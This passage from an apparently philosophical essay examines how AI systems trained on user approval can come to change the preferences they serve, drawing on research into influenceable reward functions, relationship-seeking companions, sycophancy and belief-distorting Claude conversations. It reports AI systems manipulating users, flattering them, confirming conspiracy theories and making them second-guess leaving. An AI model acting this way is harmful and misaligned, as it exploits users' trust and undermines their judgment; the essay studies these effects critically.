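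An aspirant thinks that her present rating is inadequate and looks to the person she is trying to become for a better one, so she sees no need to average the two. Hugo might feel this way about fatherhood, though he doesn't about the tiles. He might look after his niece at weekends, notice how quickly he gets bored, and suspect that his sister sees something in the child that he is missing.

Aspiration also gives Hugo chances to change his mind. After a year of weekend babysitting, he may have begun to see what his sister sees, or he may have learned that he was right to be reluctant. A pill or a vampire's bite would change him all at once, with no chance to reconsider along the way. Paul could reply that no amount of babysitting will reveal what it is like to have a child of one's own. That seems true, but when the student enrols, she does not know what it is like to love a symphony either,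 and Hugo would go on learning to be a father long after the child arrived.

Working towards a value does not guarantee that it is worth having. A boy of thirteen who coughs through his first cigarettes may be doing much the same as the music student. He dislikes the taste, believes that older smokers know a pleasure he does not, and practises until he knows it too. Many such boys probably only want to look grown-up and would be just as happy to pretend, but others want the pleasure itself, and those who persist find it. Whether it was worth acquiring depends on what smoking does to them, and neither their effort nor their later enjoyment can settle that.

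## AI systems that change the preferences they are meant to satisfy

Training an AI system on users' approval strengthens whatever behaviour has earned approval. If the system can earn more approval by changing what people want than by giving them what they already wanted, training will strengthen the behaviour that changes them. The system's influence on its users can therefore exist because it makes them glad. Vampirism doesn't exist for that reason, even though Hugo's friends are glad they became vampires. The AI system's influence can also arise without any developer intending it, whereas Anna's captor had to decide to inject her.

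### A model in which a person's evaluations can change

Developers usually train a system to maximise a reward, a number that stands for how much a person likes what the system did. Most methods assume that the person's way of assigning these numbers stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the reward for an action is

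R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the state of the world, a is the action, s′ is the state that follows, and θ is the person's cognitive state. The cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person would rate the action. Actions can change θ as well as s, so the same person may rate the same action differently before and after the system has influenced them.

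In one example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his original standards, each exposure is worth −100 and each step without one is worth 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original standards. The first exposure therefore costs 100, because Bob still rates it by his original standards, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, constant exposure earns

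−100 + 100 × (H − 1),

while leaving him alone earns 10 × H. Over two steps, leaving him alone is better, by 20 to 0. Over three steps, exposure is better, by 100 to 30, and over ten it is better by 800 to 100.

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where the change is permanent, a long enough horizon makes influence the best plan if the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it. The system gives up some reward once to change the person, then gains more at every later step, which is also how Ben's total grew.

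These sums assume that 100 points mean the same to Bob before and after the change. If he knew how the system used his ratings, he could protect himself by rating exposure at −10,000 instead of −100. But the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the contest would never end.

### Whose evaluation should count

The calculation above rates each step by the standards Bob has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others and find that each of the eight either allows objectionable influence or forbids too much. The table applies five of them to Bob over ten steps.

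| Whose standards count | Leaving Bob alone | Constant exposure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Holds people to standards they have outgrown |
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 800 | Rewards changing him |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Rewards changing him even more |
| Those he would have had without the system | 100 | −1,000 | Rules out improving on how he would have developed |
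| All the standards he could come to have | Allowed | Forbidden | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Rating every outcome by Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the rule would keep him one, and if he later gave up those beliefs, it would favour changing him back.

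Following the rule can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does not act on the ambition until an AI assistant motivates him, and he hates being a poet once he becomes one. By his original standards, the assistant should keep him writing forever. The same is true by the standards he would have had without the assistant, because he would have kept the ambition.

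Relying on Derek's standards at the end leads to a stranger plan, in which the assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of all the poetry. In Bob's case, this rule favours exposure even when there is only one step, because Bob judges the exposure by the standards it has given him.

Real training methods resemble some of these rules. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly follows the person's standards at each moment. Chatbot training often relies on people who rate an answer after reading it, which is closer to using the standards they hold at the end. A chatbot can then score well by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative.

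A short horizon removes the incentive to expose Bob, which isn't worthwhile over one or two steps, but it encourages clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time. A system with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account, but it could also gain from slower kinds of influence.

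The unanimity rule accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to have. This protects Bob, but the rule can also reject a plan because of standards he never adopts, as long as the system could have produced them. If a fitness app could make its user despise exercise, the rule could reject every suggestion the app makes, even if that change never happens. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only plan to pass, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

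### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then give another example that is mathematically identical. Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then rates further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the trainer stops nudging her, she goes back to the couch.

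Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone will think that the trainer should nudge Diana. But no rule that uses only the numbers and the way actions change them can give both answers. Rules that count a person's standards at each moment or at the end favour influencing both people, while rules that count their standards at the start, or require unanimity, leave both alone. The mathematical structure therefore cannot show which influence is legitimate. The same problem arises in using Pettigrew's weights to distinguish fatherhood from counting tiles.

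One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues reply that developers cannot expect to measure everything relevant in practice, especially not by asking people for ratings. Their reply is convincing, at least about ratings. Readers side with the trainer because they know that exercise is usually good for people and that conspiracy theories are usually false, and neither fact concerns how much Diana or Bob approves. Even Diana's case is disputable, since she may have good reason to want an evening on the couch, and nudging her against her wishes could be paternalistic.

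### Wanting an AI companion more and liking it less

Addictive drugs can make wanting grow without a matching growth in liking. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether an AI companion can have a similar effect. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make its replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, or subtracted the pattern to make them colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of this adjustment, and to conversations about either personal matters or politics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

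After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. Yet over the same weeks, people felt increasingly sad when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

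Kirk and colleagues then compared how each participant's liking and sadness changed over time, using sadness as a measure of wanting. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, the pattern one would look for based on the theory of addiction.

Ratings over a few weeks are noisy, so some people would fall into this last group by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also personal, it was about one more person for every 11.

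These results fall well short of showing addiction. A person can be sad that something is ending without craving it, and the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were twice those in a separate group who had talked to it only once, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random.

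Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health compared with a cold one. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Participants seem to have noticed part of this, because they never rated the warmer versions as more helpful. A developer would therefore reach different conclusions by asking whether a conversation was useful than by asking whether it was engaging. Judging the system by how much people wanted to come back could be even worse, since they wanted it more while their enjoyment declined.

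### Learning what one likes, or losing interest in people

People may also come to prefer AI because they have learned something about it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to one. After a five-minute text conversation, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

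This could be ordinary learning. The people who had asked for a human expected little emotional support from an AI and received more. They corrected their estimate, much as Holton and Berridge's imaginary creature does after tasting a better berry than usual. Nothing in this result suggests the conversation bypassed their judgment.

A longer study by the same team is harder to explain in this way. Working with OpenAI, the researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. The choices of people assigned impersonal topics hardly changed. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for a month learns a lot about it but very little about her friends. She may need them less for this purpose, or she may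 have lost some interest in them. The study recorded whom or what people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found signs of the second possibility. They ran five experiments, one lasting three weeks, with a total of 3,075 people, on AI that readily affirms whatever its users think. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from this AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose among styles of AI, most preferred the affirming one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

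If talking to an AI makes talking to friends less satisfying, a later preference for the AI may be quite rational, just as Dora's wish to keep smoking was rational after someone forced her to start. A lonely user's preference for an affirming chatbot may be good evidence that it is now the more pleasant company, but it is not good evidence that she is better off for having started using it.

### Approval and regret in ordinary use

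*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

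In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the riskier ones received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on these ratings without correction would reward the conversations most likely to mislead people. The ratings do not prove that training on approval caused the problem. Users often asked for the validation they received, and Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may really want to defer to an AI.

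Users' later reactions depended on what had gone wrong. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods that Claude had confirmed. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most users in this group still believed the false claims.

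When a message starts a quarrel, its sender gets the bad news from someone other than Claude, but a false belief can change how a person interprets any bad news. A user who thinks her family is conspiring against her may take their alarm as confirmation. The absence of regret in the second group is therefore very weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because the distortion that harmed these users also made them unlikely to feel regret. The researchers could also see regret only if users mentioned it in the same conversation, which made it hard to detect.

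Some people turn against a system that has drawn them in. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of users' online posts, describes people who call themselves addicted to chatbots, including one who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. Others had deliberately stopped after noticing damage to their mental health or work. These complaints deserve more weight than praise from contented users because people made them despite the chatbot's influence on what they want. However, people who post about a problem are not typical of all chatbot users.

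People can find it hard to leave an AI companion when they discuss the decision with it. In an interview for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman said she decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but her farewell conversation with it "made me second-guess everything". Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to count people in her position. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing measures of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of feeling dependent. How often people used a chatbot, and how their behaviour changed over time, seemed more informative than how long each session lasted.

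### What to serve instead of preferences

Preferences change even when no AI system is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others' answers varied more or less at random.

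Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection but ignore one that comes from tiredness. A person's choices alone do not show what caused the change. Their results also make it harder to use the preferences a person would have had without the system as a standard, because those preferences may vary from day to day.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should aim to meet standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant. On this view, a system cannot succeed merely by changing its user until she is satisfied. Psychiatry already works partly this way, since Denys judged a stimulator setting by his role as a doctor, not by how delighted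 his patient was with it.

Under this proposal, the hard part is deciding what the standards should say. A good assistant surely would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but people may disagree about whether it would get Diana off the couch. Years of using AI may also have changed the negotiators' own preferences. Still, many people with different experiences would be harder to influence in the same direction than one user alone with a chatbot, and they could discuss the standards before anyone became attached to a particular system.

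In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat preferences as central but look at how they form. They describe layers of preference, from momentary urges through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. People partly construct their preferences through what they do and the tools they use, so any system they use for long will shape those preferences. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern this influence. They propose, among other conditions, that changes in what a person values should be coherent, well grounded in evidence, free of manipulation, and endorsed on reflection.

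Looking at how preferences changed, rather than at whether they are satisfied, could distinguish a user who changed her mind after checking the facts from one who gave in to flattery. But a condition such as "free of manipulation" already assumes a view about which influences are legitimate. Coherence does not help much either, since Sally's implanted values were also coherent.

### Whether reflection escapes the influence

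Endorsement on reflection has the same problems as Christman's test and the fully informed judge, though it may seem the most promising of these conditions. A convinced conspiracy theorist can reflect at length and endorse his new outlook, and nobody can consult an ideal version of him who makes no mistakes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method of learning from real people's feedback could recover the ideal version's judgments.

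A developer could train a model to predict what users would endorse on reflection, but the training data would still come from actual people. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers and found that it sometimes favoured the answers with more potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions.

An AI system that influences a person's preferences may also help her reflect on them. Unlike Anna's heroin, an AI companion can discuss with its user whether she should give it up, and the woman who began to doubt her decision did so during such a conversation. Many users in Sharma and colleagues' data asked Claude whether they were in the wrong and accepted the answer without much independent thought. If a person reflects largely by talking to the system, her endorsement is hardly a separate check on it.

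Having people reflect after the system's influence has worn off, one possible remedy, would still treat Bob's and Diana's cases alike, as the rules based on their ratings did. After a month without the system, Bob would return to his original standards and reject the conspiracy theories. Diana would be inactive again after a month without her trainer, and she would reject the nudges.

But a real Diana is not always either tired or fresh from exercise. On a Sunday evening, rested and with no workout planned, she might say that she wants the trainer to push her during the week. Bob might also have a calm hour to compare what the system told him with other sources. Reflection is most useful at such times, when the system is not shaping the person's judgment and the person has information that did not come from it. Diana could look at how she has slept since she began exercising, and someone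 who uses an AI companion could ask her friends whether she has been happier. What they learn may count against the system even if they still want to use it.
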